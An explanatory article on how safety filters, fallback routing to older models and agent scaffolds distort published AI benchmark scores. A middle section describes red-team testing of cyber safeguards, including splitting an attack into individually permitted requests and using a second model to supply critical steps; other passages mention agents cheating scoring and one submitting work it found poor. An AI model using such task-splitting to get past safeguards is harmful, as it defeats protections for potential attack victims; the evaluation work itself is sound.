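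The scoring rule for blocked tasks can vary even within one table. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, these tasks counted as zero for both Fable models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, they counted as zero for Fable 5, but an older model completed them for Fable 5.1. Anthropic discloses this in a note under the table. Fable 5.1's lead on AutomationBench, 31.4% to 17.1%, therefore reflects both a better model and a more generous scoring rule.

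The rule is unlikely to explain the whole lead. If Fable 5 had solved 31.4% of the tasks it was allowed to attempt, its filters would have had to block 46% of all tasks to bring its score down to 17.1% (1 − 17.1/31.4 ≈ 0.46), a very high share for ordinary office work. Anthropic doesn't give the actual share, so readers can't remove the effect.

Testers cannot see when some safeguards apply. According to a passage that a Hacker News commenter quoted from the first version of the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic had added interventions that made the model less effective at helping to develop frontier language models, and users would not see when they applied. An outside evaluator testing AI research skills through the public endpoint would have recorded the resulting weak answers as the model's own failures. No scoring rule could have corrected this, because the evaluator would have needed to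 know which answers the safeguard had affected. Two days after the launch, Anthropic revised the card and replaced the hidden safeguard with a fallback to another model.

### Several products from one set of weights

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model under two names. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone, while Mythos 5.1 is limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A vetted partner can therefore get an answer that the public can't, although the same weights are behind both endpoints. At launch in September 2026, Anthropic described these arrangements:

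| Customer | What the customer reaches | What the filters allow |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Fable 5.1 | Finding flaws in source code, but not building attacks on them, penetration testing or scanning compiled programs; research biology goes to an Opus model |
| Vetted life scientists | Mythos 5.1 | Professional biology research, with all other safeguards still on |
| Vetted cybersecurity teams | Some Opus and Sonnet models, with Mythos models to follow | More defensive security work than the public can do |
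| Enterprise users of Claude Security | Mythos 5.1 inside a code-scanning product | Scanning code for flaws and suggesting patches for people to review |

A model's name is a poor guide to what a customer can do with it. Claude Security, for example, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to any enterprise customer, but it limits what customers can ask the model to do. A cyber score for Mythos 5.1 with its filters off describes neither Claude Security nor Fable 5.1.

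The same system card also uses the names Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 differently from chapter to chapter. In the cyber chapter, Mythos 5.1 is the model with its safeguards off. In the chapter on harmful requests, the production filters are off throughout, and Mythos 5.1 means the API without a system prompt while Fable 5.1 means claude.ai with one. A reader who applied the cyber chapter's definition there would attribute an improvement to the filters when it came from the system prompt.

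Mythos scores are still good evidence about Fable on tasks that the filters leave alone. Before the launch, METR tested Mythos 5.1 on AI research tasks over ten business days and concluded that it was probably more capable than the public models of the time. Fable 5.1 has the same weights, so the finding should largely hold for it wherever no filter intervenes.

Customers can also get different filters under the same model name. Through its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic removes some blocks on Opus 5 for people who look for software flaws professionally, and companies can apply to have the blocks on penetration testing removed. Two evaluators could run the same security benchmark on "Opus 5 with safeguards", one from an ordinary account and one from a verified account, and correctly report different scores.

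OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber abilities. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, June 2026) reported that OpenAI gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group, so evaluators need to report the customer's Daybreak tier as well as the model when they give a safeguard score for Astra.

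### Testing the protections themselves

Some outside teams test the filters directly. Anthropic hired three companies to attack the cyber safeguards of Opus 5 and, five weeks later, of Fable 5.1.

| Tester | Product | Design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 5 | About 100 hours of attacks | Completed one task with prompts written for that task; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Opus 5 | About 16 hours of varied attacks, plus an automated attacker | Completed no task |
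| Gray Swan | Opus 5 | Automated attacker, 150 attempts per task | Completed no task |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No working attack from Fable 5.1 alone; four with help from a second model |
| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could weaponise |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacker on 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 questions | No working attacks; useful information on 2 questions |

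The Trajectory Labs result for Fable 5.1 could be counted as 11 breaks, 10, 4 or none, depending on the scoring rule. The testers reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted work, finding and repairing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into requests that were each acceptable under Anthropic's policy. Six of those sessions produced no working attack, and the other four succeeded only because a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

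Anthropic's reasons for "none" are that Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall goal, and that Anthropic expects less capable models to get comparable results without help. The second reason matters more, because Fable 5.1 added little if the weaker model could have built the attacks alone. If the weaker model could not, those four sessions show that an attacker can get real help past the filters. Anthropic does not report testing the weaker model alone, which would have been an easy way to find out.

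Gray Swan's figures are easier to interpret. Its attacker got useful answers to none of 100 harmful questions and to 2 of 100 questions that could serve either attack or defence. Zero successes in 100 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). These rates apply only to that attacker and those questions. A more skilled or better-informed team might do better, as AISI did when it found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards.

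All these results describe the protections, not the model. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have the same weights, but Mythos 5.1 wrote working attacks in 98% of its Firefox attempts, while Trajectory Labs got no working attack from Fable 5.1 alone in 74 hours. The results for Fable 5.1 also don't apply to vetted customers, whose filters are looser by design.

A good safeguard score can also come from a filter that blocks too much. Fable 5.1's filters flagged every example in Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests, but so would a filter that blocked all cyber requests. Anthropic therefore measured how often the filters stopped purely defensive coding. They blocked much less of it than Fable 5's filters did, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

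## Whose score is it when a router or fallback model answers?

Claude Fable 5.1 probably performed like Claude Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's cyber tests because Opus 4.8 answered the requests that the filters flagged. A score published under one model's name can include another model's answers if a router or a safeguard sends requests to that other model.

### Routing by difficulty and routing by risk

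When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. Programmers using OpenAI's API chose the model themselves. Routing saves computing power on simple questions, and users don't have to work out which model a hard question needs.

A safeguard fallback responds to risk instead of difficulty and hands the flagged request to an older, less capable model. At Anthropic, the replacement depends on the model and the subject:

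| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology research | Opus 5 | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Building frontier language models | An Opus model | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic sets these rules according to what each model can do. Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at long research projects that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is better at biology, so its classifiers resemble Fable 5's. The fallback lets people with a good reason to ask about a virus still get an answer, while limiting those with a bad reason to help from a model that was already on sale. This reduces the risk only if the older model is much weaker on the subject. The older model also has its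 own safeguards and may refuse too.

Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* reported that most cybersecurity tasks sent to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own list of rerouted tasks is narrower and has the same limits as Fable 5.1's filters, so Opus 5.5 can still look for flaws in source code. A code review benchmark would therefore mostly measure Opus 5.5, while an exploit-writing benchmark would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

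A handover usually affects later requests too. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on the older model until the user switches back. On the API, Anthropic remembers for about an hour which model took over and sends later requests in that conversation straight to it, so customers don't pay for attempts that would probably fail again. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests and a classifier flags the fifth. If the routing holds, the older model answers 196 of the requests (98%), even though the classifier declined only one (0.5%).

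Anthropic recognises the conversation by a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of its opening text. If an evaluator repeats a task within the hour, the second attempt might therefore start on the older model, in which case the two attempts would not be independent.

### Which GPT-5 did METR test?

In an August 2025 report, METR estimated that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR called the model "GPT-5", which was also ChatGPT's name for the router and the models behind it. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Lucas Sato, who works at METR, confirmed that the tested model was gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model. He agreed that it would be good to specify this and pointed out that the section on METR's evaluation in OpenAI's system card was clearer.

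Confidentiality doesn't explain the omission, since OpenAI itself had published the model's name. Sato listed METR's redactions from the report as details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI, none of which concerned the name.

METR had good reason to test the reasoning model alone, because its report was about dangerous capabilities and anyone who wanted the stronger model could call it through the API. But the figure of 2 hours and 17 minutes did not apply when ChatGPT's router sent a user's question to the fast model. If someone had later run the same tasks through ChatGPT and got a lower figure, GPT-5 could have appeared to get worse when the router had only switched models.

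### How a second model changes the score

Let *r* be the share of test items that a second model answers. The published score is then a composite:

score = (1 − *r*) × *A* + *r* × *B*

*A* is the chosen model's score on the items it kept, and *B* is the fallback model's score on the others.

Suppose a new model takes a test of 100 questions and its safeguards send 10 of them to an older model. The new model solves 63 of its 90 questions (70%), and the older one solves 4 of its 10 (40%). The composite score is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%. If the new model had answered everything, it would have scored between 63% and 73%. If it had solved 8 of the 10 rerouted questions, it would have scored 71%, and the composite would have understated its ability by 4 points.

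In general, the composite differs from the chosen model's own score by *r* × (*A*′ − *B*), where *A*′ is what the chosen model would have scored on the rerouted items. An evaluator can measure *r* and *B* through an ordinary endpoint, but measuring *A*′ requires access to the model with the filters off. A large *r* changes the score little if the older model is just as good at the rerouted items, while even a small *r* can matter if the older model fails nearly all of them.

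Anthropic published both kinds of score for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test made up of long tasks in a command-line terminal. The model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1, which had the public safeguards on. Opus 5 scored 52.3%, so the model's lead was 8.6 points as Mythos 5.1 and 3.5 points as Fable 5.1.

If the safeguards caused the whole 5.1-point gap, they must have affected at least 5.1% of the tasks, because the model can lose at most full credit on each task. If the Mythos version would have beaten the fallback by 30 points on the flagged tasks, they made up about 17% of the test. Chance may account for some of the gap. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, uses a version of the test with 66 tasks, so 5.1 points is only three or four tasks.

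A router creates a different problem, because it gives each model the questions that suit it. Suppose it sends 60 easy questions to a fast model, which solves 57 (95%), and 40 hard ones to a reasoning model, which solves 24 (60%). The composite score is 81%. The reasoning model might have solved 59 of the easy questions too, for a score of 83% on the whole test. In that case, the composite is only 2 points below the reasoning model's own score, and the separate scores are more misleading because a tester who compared them would wrongly rank the fast model first.

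### How benchmark operators scored Fable 5

When Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, independent testers had to choose a rule for scoring answers that came from a router or fallback model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compares what they did.

Artificial Analysis (2026) turned the fallback on and counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten tests, with 64.9 points. Artificial Analysis reported that about 8% of tasks had gone to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions.

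Vals AI, another benchmarking company, published Fable 5's scores both with the fallback on and with each refusal counted as a failure. The two scores hardly differed on its overall index (75.14% against 74.92%). On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and 55.56% without it, which moved it from second place to 94th.

If both GPQA scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 supplied the other 37.6 points, or about 40% of the correct answers credited to Fable 5. The safeguards then rerouted between 37.6% and 44.4% of the questions, since Opus 4.8 got 37.6% right and Fable 5 answered at least 55.56% itself. The 93.18% score with the fallback may be close to what Fable 5 would have scored if it had answered every question, because Opus 4.8 evidently does very well on this test. The 55.56% is a poor estimate of Fable 5's knowledge, but it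 is what an API customer without a fallback would get.

Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks, separates the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone from those in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on the first group and 17.6% on the second. Over all tasks, the combined pass rate was 22.0%, against 24.0% for GPT-5.5. On only the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. Comparing the models on those tasks is fairer, because both face the same tasks and Opus 4.8 contributes nothing, but it leaves out the kinds of task that Anthropic's filters catch.

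These figures don't fit the reported rerouting rate. According to the article, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, which would make the composite 0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% ≈ 21.0%. A composite of 22.0% would require a rerouted share of (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6), or about 15% (13% to 17% allowing for rounding). The 35% may count something else, such as tasks in which the filters flagged any request, or the operators may have weighted the tasks differently.

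Other published rates are also difficult to compare, because the testers counted different things:

| Model and test | Share rerouted | Counted in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, GDPval-AA (professional work) | 2% | Tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5, whole Intelligence Index | About 8% | Tasks | Artificial Analysis |
| Fable 5, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) | 9% | Tasks | Artificial Analysis |
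| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 38–44% | Questions, calculated from two scores | *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* |
| Fable 5.1, whole Intelligence Index | About 4% | Output tokens | Artificial Analysis |

The two figures for the whole index measure different things, rerouted tasks and the fallback's share of tokens, so they don't show that rerouting halved between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. A task that switches models near the end counts fully as a rerouted task but adds few tokens to the fallback's share, and a rerouted short question uses far fewer tokens than an agent task that runs for hours. Anthropic made the filters more precise and expected about 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session than with Fable 5's earlier safeguards, but the index figures neither confirm nor contradict that.

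A published reroute rate lets readers estimate how much of a score each model earned. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable 5 scored 53% with 9% of tasks rerouted to Opus 4.8, which scored a little over 7 points lower on its own, at about 46%. If Opus 4.8 did as well on the rerouted questions as on the rest, it earned about 4 of the 53 points and Fable 5 earned 49. Without its filters, Fable 5 would then have scored between 49%, if it missed every rerouted question, and 58%, if it got them all right. On the questions it kept, Fable 5 must have led Opus 4.8 by almost 8 points (7 / 0.91 ≈ 7.7), because Opus 4.8 answered the other 9% in both entries.

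DeepLearning.AI's article concluded that the safeguards had made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly. That is true for the subjects the filters block, at least for testers who have only the public endpoint. For other subjects, testers can still give a useful range for Fable 5's score if they report the share of prompts that were rerouted and score the rerouted and remaining prompts separately.

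### What "with fallback" means on a leaderboard

Artificial Analysis lists Anthropic's newer model as "Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)". "Max" is the reasoning setting, and "with fallback" means another model may have answered some of the questions. The label doesn't include the other model's name or the share of questions it answered.

Artificial Analysis has not labeled its entries consistently. According to its *Opus 5* (2026), the company also ran Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback, but its *Claude Opus 5* lists Opus 5 simply as "Claude Opus 5 (Max)". In June, the company described its leading entry as "Claude Fable 5 (with Opus 4.8 fallback, 60)", and in September it called the same model "Claude Fable 5 (max, 62)". A reader comparing the entries for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 could easily think that only Opus 5.5 ran with a fallback.

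Opus 5 probably relied less on fallback models than Fable 5 did. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to step in about 85% less often than Fable 5's, according to Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5*, and Opus 5 has no biology fallback. Opus 5.5 has one, so it is likely to hand off more questions on a science test than Opus 5 did. The effect on its score may be small, since those questions go to Opus 5, which was Anthropic's newest Opus model two months earlier. Flagged cyber tasks go to Opus 4.8, an older model, so each one could lower Opus 5.5's score more.

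A fallback also gives a model a second chance that other models may not have. In its methodology for version 5.0.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis acknowledges that a score may fall when every available API for a proprietary model blocks a question, but it considers the effect immaterial. The tiny difference between Vals AI's two overall scores suggests that this is plausible for a broad index. The effect would matter in a ranking on biology or cybersecurity alone, because Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly every question in those areas.

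### A user whose tasks reroute more often

A composite score may seem the right measure of the product even if it is a poor measure of the model, since Anthropic's apps switch models by default. But it describes a user whose requests trigger the filters as often as the benchmark's do. Take the invented model that solves 70% of the tasks it keeps, with a fallback that solves 40% of the rest:

| User | Share rerouted | Success rate |
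|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 2% | 69% |
| Someone whose work resembles the benchmark | 10% | 67% |
| Security engineer | 60% | 52% |

Suppose a rival model without a fallback solves 62% of tasks of every kind. It scores 5 points lower on the benchmark and is 7 points worse for the office worker, but 10 points better for the security engineer. The two products are equal when the safeguards reroute about 27% of a user's tasks ((70 − 62) / (70 − 40) ≈ 0.27). In practice, the 70% and 40% scores would also change with the user's work, so the engineer would need results on security tasks, not just a different value of *r*.

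Such differences between users are realistic. Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back on 2% of professional work tasks. Anthropic, however, tells users of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to expect high fallback rates on cybersecurity tasks and doesn't recommend either model for professional biology research. Anthropic's average fallback rate of under 5% of sessions is therefore a poor estimate for either group.

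### What the API response reveals

Anthropic's API returns a field that names the answering model. It also returns a marker showing where one model handed over to another and what kind of request caused the handover, and a usage record listing every attempt by every model.

Counting the markers misses some of the older model's answers. When Anthropic sends a later request straight to the older model, no model has declined that request, so the response contains no marker. The evaluator has to count from the usage record instead.

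Many programs stream a response, receiving it piece by piece as the model writes it. If the filter stops the chosen model partway through a streamed answer, the older model continues from the text already written. The first piece of the stream still names the model that the evaluator asked for, so software that reads only that piece credits the whole answer to that model. Without streaming, the older model starts again without the partial answer. Two evaluators who both report "with fallback" could therefore have tested somewhat different systems.

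The fallback can also fail because the older model has reached its rate limit, in which case the API returns the original refusal. An evaluator that runs many tasks at once may therefore record more refusals than one that runs them slowly. Evaluators can let Anthropic pick the replacement or name it themselves. Naming it makes a test easier to repeat, because Anthropic doesn't publish each model's default routes in its model listing and may change its recommendations. Evaluators can also give the named model its own reasoning setting, so a label such as "max" may apply to only one of the two models.

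UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how the institute's Inspect software handles these cases. Inspect records which model served each response and counts the handovers in each task. If no fallback is set, the evaluator can have Inspect report a refusal as an error instead of scoring it as a wrong answer. The fallback works only on Anthropic's own API. If an evaluator runs the same script through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting, so refusals aren't passed to another model.

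The log may still lack the reason for a switch. Anthropic's documentation shows the refusal category in the handover marker, but UK AISI's documentation says the API doesn't report the category when a fallback model answers. The difference may reflect a change to the API, so an evaluator who wants to separate cyber handovers from biology ones should check a few real responses first. Claude Code, which some evaluators used to test Fable 5, recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers who saved only the answers could not tell which model had written them.

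## How much of an agent's score comes from its scaffold?

A tester who runs a model in Claude Code relies on Anthropic's software to record which model answered. The same software determines what the model sees before each step and when an attempt ends, so it can also change the score. METR has treated the scaffold as part of what it tests since *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which describes an agent as an AI model plus a scaffold.

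How much a scaffold contributes varies widely. METR found no clear difference between its own plain scaffolds and two that developers had tuned for their models. When ARC Prize ran one model on the same puzzle games with two scaffolds, the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The scaffold seems to matter most when it leaves out something the model needs, such as the model's own earlier reasoning.

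### What happens at each step

The scaffold starts each attempt by giving the model the task, a list of tools and any advice on how to work, and then passes commands and results back and forth.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, so scaffolds often cut long command outputs before sending them back. If a scan of the target network prints 1,500 lines and the scaffold keeps the first 1,000, the model never receives line 1,200, which lists a vulnerable machine. The attempt then fails for a reason unrelated to the model's hacking ability.

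After enough steps, an agent's full history no longer fits in the model's context window. The scaffold can drop the oldest messages (rolling truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction). It can also let the model write notes and carry those forward. A separate choice is whether the model gets back the private reasoning behind its earlier actions or only the actions.

Scaffolds also handle errors. If a request times out, the scaffold can send it again or let the attempt fail. METR had to add such retries to the versions of Claude Code and Codex that it tested.

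The scaffold also needs a rule for when an attempt ends. An attempt may end when the model calls a "submit" tool, uses up its budget or stops issuing commands. Some tasks accept intermediate submissions and return feedback, which a model can use to improve its work or to look for ways to cheat the scoring.

METR mostly uses two scaffolds of its own, ReAct and Triframe. It describes them, and the two developers' products, roughly as follows:

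| Scaffold | How it chooses the next action | Prompting and tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model acts, sees the result and repeats | Simple prompts, not tuned for any model family |
| Triframe | One copy of the model advises, several propose actions, several rate them, and the scaffold runs the top-rated one | Built for o1-preview, now used for reasoning models generally |
| Codex | A simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated file editor | Elaborate prompts, tuned for OpenAI's models |
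| Claude Code | A simple loop that can start helper agents to search code or plan | Elaborate prompts, tuned for Anthropic's models |

METR's Triframe is the most complicated loop of the four. The developers have put much of their effort into prompts, such as instructions to keep a to-do list on long jobs, and into fitting the scaffold to their own models.

### METR's scaffolds against Claude Code and Codex

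METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR usually measures it with its own scaffolds, so sceptics have asked whether the figures are too low.

In February 2026, METR (2026) published a direct comparison of scaffolds. It had already measured time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so it reran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. It then used bootstrapping, which resamples the results at random many times, to see how often one scaffold came out ahead of the other. A scaffold that comes out ahead in half of the samples is level with the other.

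| Model | Developer's scaffold | METR's scaffold | Draws won by the developer's scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Code | ReAct | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codex | Triframe | 14.5% |

Claude Code and ReAct were almost exactly tied. Codex did worse than Triframe in 85.5% of METR's draws, short of the usual threshold of about 97.5% for a significant difference. Neither result proves that the scaffolds are equally good, because time horizons have wide margins of error and the test could have missed a moderate advantage.

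METR took some care not to disadvantage the developers' scaffolds. It read transcripts of tasks on which they had done much worse than METR's own, found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also checked for cheating with an automated scanner and read the flagged transcripts. When the curve for Claude Code suggested that the agent might be short of tokens, METR quadrupled the agent's token budget, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

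The comparison favoured METR's scaffolds, because METR tested each developer's scaffold against whichever of its own two seemed to work better with that model. Its preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If METR had used ReAct for both models, Codex might have looked stronger.

The transcripts contain possible reasons why the tuned products did not do better. GPT-5 in Codex often finished with a short report that offered to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once reached the last step of a four-step plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it used most of them in a script that never printed the results.

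METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes. A person would have told Codex to carry on or Claude Code to start again. An unattended test therefore differs from what users experience, even when it runs in the developer's scaffold.

The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues the opposite, that much of the recent change in what AI can do for people came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR's chart misses it because METR never tests inside them. The second claim is wrong. Besides the February comparison, METR had tried Claude Code with Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and saw no major improvement. The first claim could still be true, because METR measures only whether a model can finish long tasks alone, and a scaffold that doesn't help with that can still make the model far more useful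 to a programmer who supervises it.

Replacing the underlying test infrastructure also seems to matter little. When METR moved to new software and a larger task suite, it re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. METR (2026) attributes the changes in the estimates mainly to the tasks and random noise, and a relatively small share to the infrastructure. It did not re-estimate some models, such as GPT-3, because their tool-calling scaffolds would have needed significant changes. A scaffold that suits today's models may not work with older ones, which limits how long any scaffold can serve as a common standard.

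The February results are also about older models. METR expected the difference to be small for other recent models too, and planned to keep checking. It thought GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for coding, might do much better in Codex than GPT-5 did, but doubted that the time horizon would more than double. A doubling would still be a large change in a published score.

### Testing many models in many scaffolds

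Two models and four scaffolds are too few to show how often the choice of scaffold matters. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. Before this paper, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same scaffold. Published comparisons between models had therefore mixed the effects of the model and the scaffold.

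On two of the benchmarks, the researchers compared a scaffold written for the benchmark with a generalist scaffold they used across several. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software repairs, and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split of 11 to 1 or wider would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and a split of 9 to 3 or wider about 15% of the time. Some of the 12 comparisons use the same model at two reasoning settings, so even the first result is a little less certain than that.

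This doesn't contradict METR's finding. The CORE-Bench scaffold has prompts that direct the model towards the benchmark's kind of task, so some of the credit for its score belongs to the people who worked out how to approach those tasks. Claude Code and Codex are general products that weren't written for METR's tasks. The specialised scaffolds also cost more to run in 20 of 24 comparisons.

On Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of everyday tasks on websites, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better in one called SeeAct. Testing every model in either scaffold would therefore have favoured one company. GPT-5 in SeeAct cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse cost $1,577, while their accuracy differed by two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the ninefold difference in cost came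 from each.

The researchers also found errors that scores alone would not have revealed. The prompt for one customer service scaffold included real benchmark questions as worked examples, so the researchers excluded its results. AssistantBench, a test of web research, required agents to return nothing if they could not find an answer, but the scaffold's instructions were to answer and mark the answer as uncertain. Some models lost marks for giving an explanation instead of a blank. On the three benchmarks examined most closely, agents hit an obstacle in the scaffold or test environment, such as a crashed browser, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Many testers never look for such obstacles, though not every one of them caused the failure.

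#### Separating the model from the scaffold

An invented example shows what it would take to divide the credit. Two models attempt the same tasks in two scaffolds:

| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 60% | 48% | 54% |
| Model Q | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| Average | 55% | 55% | 55% |

On average, the two scaffolds score the same and the models differ by only 2 points. But switching scaffolds changes the models' scores by 12 points each in opposite directions and reverses their ranking, which statisticians call an interaction. A tester who used only Scaffold 1 would report that P leads by 10 points, and adding more tasks would not change that result.

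Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied this kind of analysis to a larger version of the leaderboard's data, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and to a second collection of benchmarks. They count the same model at two reasoning settings as two models. For each benchmark, they estimated how reliably it ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *I*/*t* + *S*/*s* + *R*/(*t* × *s*))

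*M* is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. *I* is the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, *S* is the variance from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and *R* is the remaining variance. *t* and *s* are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. The formula leaves out any benefit a scaffold gives every model equally, because it doesn't change the ranking.

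Adding tasks shrinks *I*/*t* and *R*/(*t* × *s*) but leaves *S*/*s* unchanged. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of any of the nine benchmarks by at most 0.10. For Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. If the 0.153 assumes a single scaffold, as their other estimates suggest, then *S* is about 5.5 times *M*. Even with unlimited tasks, a tester would then need about 17 scaffolds to reach a reliability of 0.75 (1 / (1 + 5.5/17) ≈ 0.76).

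Rankings of complete systems, each a model paired with a scaffold, were much more reliable (0.935 to 0.994) than rankings of models alone (0.148 to 0.841). A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which product to buy even if it doesn't reliably show which company has the better model.

To measure the effect of changing the scaffold directly, the researchers estimated how closely the model rankings from two different scaffolds would agree. The estimated agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web. The second estimate has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577, so the true agreement could be anywhere from almost none to moderate. Most benchmarks had only two scaffolds. On the competitive programming benchmark, 13 models were tested in only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so just one model ran in both scaffolds.

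Across all nine benchmarks, the analysis found about even odds that models differ more than scaffolds do. It found an 84% probability that changing the scaffold has a larger effect than changing the model on which individual tasks an agent solves, so two scaffolds with the same average score may succeed on different tasks. An evaluator testing for one particular dangerous capability therefore has more reason to try several scaffolds than one who wants only an average score.

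The researchers checked their adjusted estimates of the models against four benchmarks they had left out of the analysis. The adjusted estimates agreed with all four better than plain average scores did. For example, agreement with the ranking on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was 0.52 for the plain averages and 0.81 for the adjusted estimates, where 1 is perfect agreement. That comparison includes only seven models, and the uncertainty intervals overlap.

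### Why the gap on ARC-AGI-3 is so large

ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. The agent must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and it scores well only if it needs few actions compared with human players. ARC Prize tests models with a deliberately plain scaffold, the Standard harness, so that every company's model faces the same conditions.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages when the history passed 175,000 characters. A model playing under these conditions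 has to work out the rules of the game again on every turn.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the truncation with compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex. On the benchmark's public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with about one-sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI ran this comparison on its own model. It did not publish a separate score for each setting, so readers can't tell which change helped more. It also measured its history limit in tokens instead of characters, which it says makes little difference because most of the text is game grids.

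ARC Prize's own tests soon supported the argument. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for OpenAI's next flagship model with the Standard harness and with a second one, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. ARC Prize ran both on its semi-private games at every reasoning setting:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
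|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

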